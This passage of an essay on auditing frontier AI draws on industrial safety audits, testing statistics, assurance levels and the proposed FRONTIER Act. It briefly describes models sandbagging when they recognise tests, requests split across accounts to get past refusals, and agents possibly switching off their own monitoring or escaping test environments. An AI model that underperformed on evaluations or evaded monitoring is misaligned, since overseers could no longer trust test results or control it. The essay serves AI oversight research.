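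Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request but answer it when someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. An auditor who tested only single conversations would miss this. Poor understanding of the hazards makes every kind of audit less reliable, and it may affect procedural audits most, because procedures don't cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

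### One model, many copies

Developers sell the same model to many customers, so one flaw can cause failures for all of them at once. If 1,000 plants each have a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident every year, independently of one another, the chance that they all get through a decade without an accident is about 1 in 22,000. Such a decade would therefore be strong evidence that the risk was lower. If 1,000 customers instead use one model, which has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of failing for all of them together, the average number of customer failures is the same. But the chance of a decade without any is 99 per cent, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the risk was lower.

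Because every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, millions of uneventful uses are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, at least against flaws that need an unusual trigger. But an examiner who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can often correct it centrally, whereas a refinery inspector has to visit every site.

### Thousands of tests

Testers can attack a model thousands of times before its release, so they can gather evidence about its safeguards much faster than is possible for a dam or a refinery. If 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 0.1 per cent on the success rate of such attempts.

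The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Even at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, attackers who made a million attempts would succeed about 1,000 times. Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a computer system, has a similar limit. Brundage and colleagues say that an easy break-in proves the defences are weak, but a failed one does not prove they would stop a more capable attacker.

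A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging, it could seem less dangerous than it is. If a model recognised nine in ten of the 3,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only 300 tests would be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use would be 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. The testers would not know how many tests it had recognised, so they could not make this correction. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine a model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging, and that developers promise not to train models on the auditors' questions.

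Even with these limits, outsiders can learn more from testing a model directly than from testing a dam. A model's record is less informative than a dam's, however, because there are few developers, their systems change quickly and copies of the same model fail together.

### Can AI borrow other industries' audits?

Some researchers think that auditing arrangements from older industries can be adapted for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers writing about domestic safety regulation were generally optimistic about building on proven frameworks. Brundage and colleagues argue for this approach in detail. They point out that financial auditors and penetration testers already examine secret information and give outsiders usable conclusions, so confidentiality need not prevent outside scrutiny of AI. Many of them work for organisations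 that assess AI or promote such assessments, which gives them expertise but also an interest in the proposal.

Oversight arrangements can be well established without being effective. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software, but they state that they did not directly measure how well the audits worked. Brundage and colleagues also describe serious failures, including one in which the American aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. The older industries offer useful designs and warnings, but none of the designs has been shown to prevent rare disasters.

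### False comfort

Critics worry that a weak audit could be worse than none because it makes a dangerous system look trustworthy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which concerns software for interpreting DNA evidence, argues that a badly designed standard can contribute to such "audit washing". An auditor can follow the standard and still not produce the result its creators wanted. The paper also cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit may comply without fully assessing bias. *Auditing of AI* (2024) similarly warns that safety audits can become box-ticking exercises that create a false sense of security and raise the risk of an accident.

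Industry offers some evidence that officials relax their scrutiny when they see a certificate, as OSHA did with Responsible Care members and the Coast Guard did with the Deepwater Horizon. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, goes further, dismissing outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

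Without outside audits, people would have to rely on developers' own claims, which are no more scientific than the audits. METR's disagreements with Anthropic show that a reviewer can reduce false comfort by publishing an unfavourable finding. The risk of false comfort is greatest when readers learn only that a company has been audited. If they also learn what the auditor tested and what it could not see, they have less reason to trust the result too much. Regulators can reduce the risk further by inspecting audited companies no less often than others.

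### Procedures as a first step

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend rules that require companies to manage their own risks. They think AI has too many uses and changes too fast for regulators to write detailed technical rules for all of it. They argue that companies know their systems best, so the law should make them look for hazards, act on what they find and keep people in charge. Such rules may start to work before anyone enforces them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that companies can change their behaviour in anticipation of regulation.

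Coglianese and Crum cite one study that found lower toxic air pollution in American states that required plants to plan how to prevent it, and another that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt safety plans. These results are more encouraging than those from studies of Responsible Care, a programme run by industry. But pollution and food poisoning are frequent enough for regulators to see whether a plan is working. The evidence does not show that planning prevents rare disasters, and Coglianese and Crum say that good results are "never guaranteed".

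A developer without procedures would struggle to run tests or fix faults consistently, so requiring procedures is a sensible start. The risk is that regulators stop there. After three decades, ISO 14001 still sets no specific level of environmental performance. A law could reduce this risk by setting a date by which auditors must also test the safeguards.

### Who appoints and pays the auditors

Of all the proposals for AI audits, having auditors appointed and paid independently has the best industrial evidence. The randomised Gujarat experiment and the supply-chain audits both support it. There is strong evidence that these arrangements affect auditors' honesty, but it does not show that honest auditors would recognise an unfamiliar danger in an AI model.

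Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding for auditors, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one because the evidence is limited. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. They also propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, which could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

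The change in Gujarat relied on repeat readings by a second team as well as independent payment. Repeating tests should be easier with AI if the developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model, since the second team can run the same test on the same system. Finding the second team may be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations.

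### Levels of assurance tied to access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a brief examination from a thorough one.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and some of the model's workings | Faults outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
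| 3 | Several years | All models, and any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

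The levels measure how confident auditors are in their conclusions, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards were terrible. Companies might still advertise their level as if it were a safety rating.

The disaster inquiries moderately support giving auditors more access. The Deepwater Horizon's certifier had not seen the inspections that found overdue work on the blowout preventer, and better access could have changed that. At Texas City, however, executives had the warnings and did too little. More access helps auditors find faults, but someone still has to make the company correct them.

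### Testing named safeguards

An auditor could name each important safeguard and try to defeat it, instead of asking whether the developer has a process for controlling misuse. One team might try to get weapons instructions past the classifiers, another might try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, and a third might test whether an AI agent could switch off its own monitoring. The auditor would then report how many attempts each team made and how many succeeded.

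The auditor should test the system that customers use, because a safeguard may work on a special test version but not on the product. Brundage and colleagues note that some defences, such as those meant to detect one person using several accounts, are difficult to test if the company gives testers special treatment. Testers may need to pose as ordinary customers, with legal protection if they break the company's terms of use in good faith.

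False records of equipment checks at Texas City show why records are not enough, and British inspectors' scores for procedures were only weakly related to their scores for incidents. This is fairly good evidence against relying on procedures alone. The evidence for outside tests of critical controls is less direct, because no industrial study covered here shows that plants whose controls pass such tests have fewer major accidents. The case for these tests rests mainly on engineering logic, which is strong for a gas detector and somewhat weaker for an AI model that may recognise the test.

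### Incidents and near misses

Counts of leaks are more informative about explosions than counts of falls are, and AI developers could report similar precursors. A useful definition of a precursor would include every time a model reached a system it had no permission to use, whether or not it did damage. Without a fixed definition, a developer that looked carefully for such events would appear more dangerous than one that ignored them.

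The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the largest developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

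Industrial experience supports reporting problems as a way to learn, but only weakly supports using those reports to rank companies. A report of the ice at Longford might have led someone to discover the danger. But staff at AI companies may fear blame for reporting problems, as seafarers did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may keep quiet if they think speaking up will change nothing. A law should therefore punish concealing an incident much more severely than the incident itself, and protect employees who report one.

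### Licensing auditors

The FRONTIER Act would also license auditors. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. For the very largest, licensed organisations would also assess whether the frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This second assessment is much more useful, because a company can fully comply with a poor framework. In September the bill was still in committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

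Evidence from industry gives only weak support for licensing auditors as a measure on its own. Certified auditors in Gujarat filed false reports, and classification societies differ greatly in how often they find breaches of the same code. Licensing can exclude unskilled auditors, but it does not make the remaining ones strict.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that the bill would keep auditors honest because the government could revoke a licence when an auditor's work "does not hold up in the field". But a careless auditor of catastrophic risks could work for decades before a disaster exposed the mistake. The government would need a quicker test, such as having a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's work, as in Gujarat. Licensing would then have much better evidence behind it, because auditors would risk their licences over errors that someone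 could find within weeks.
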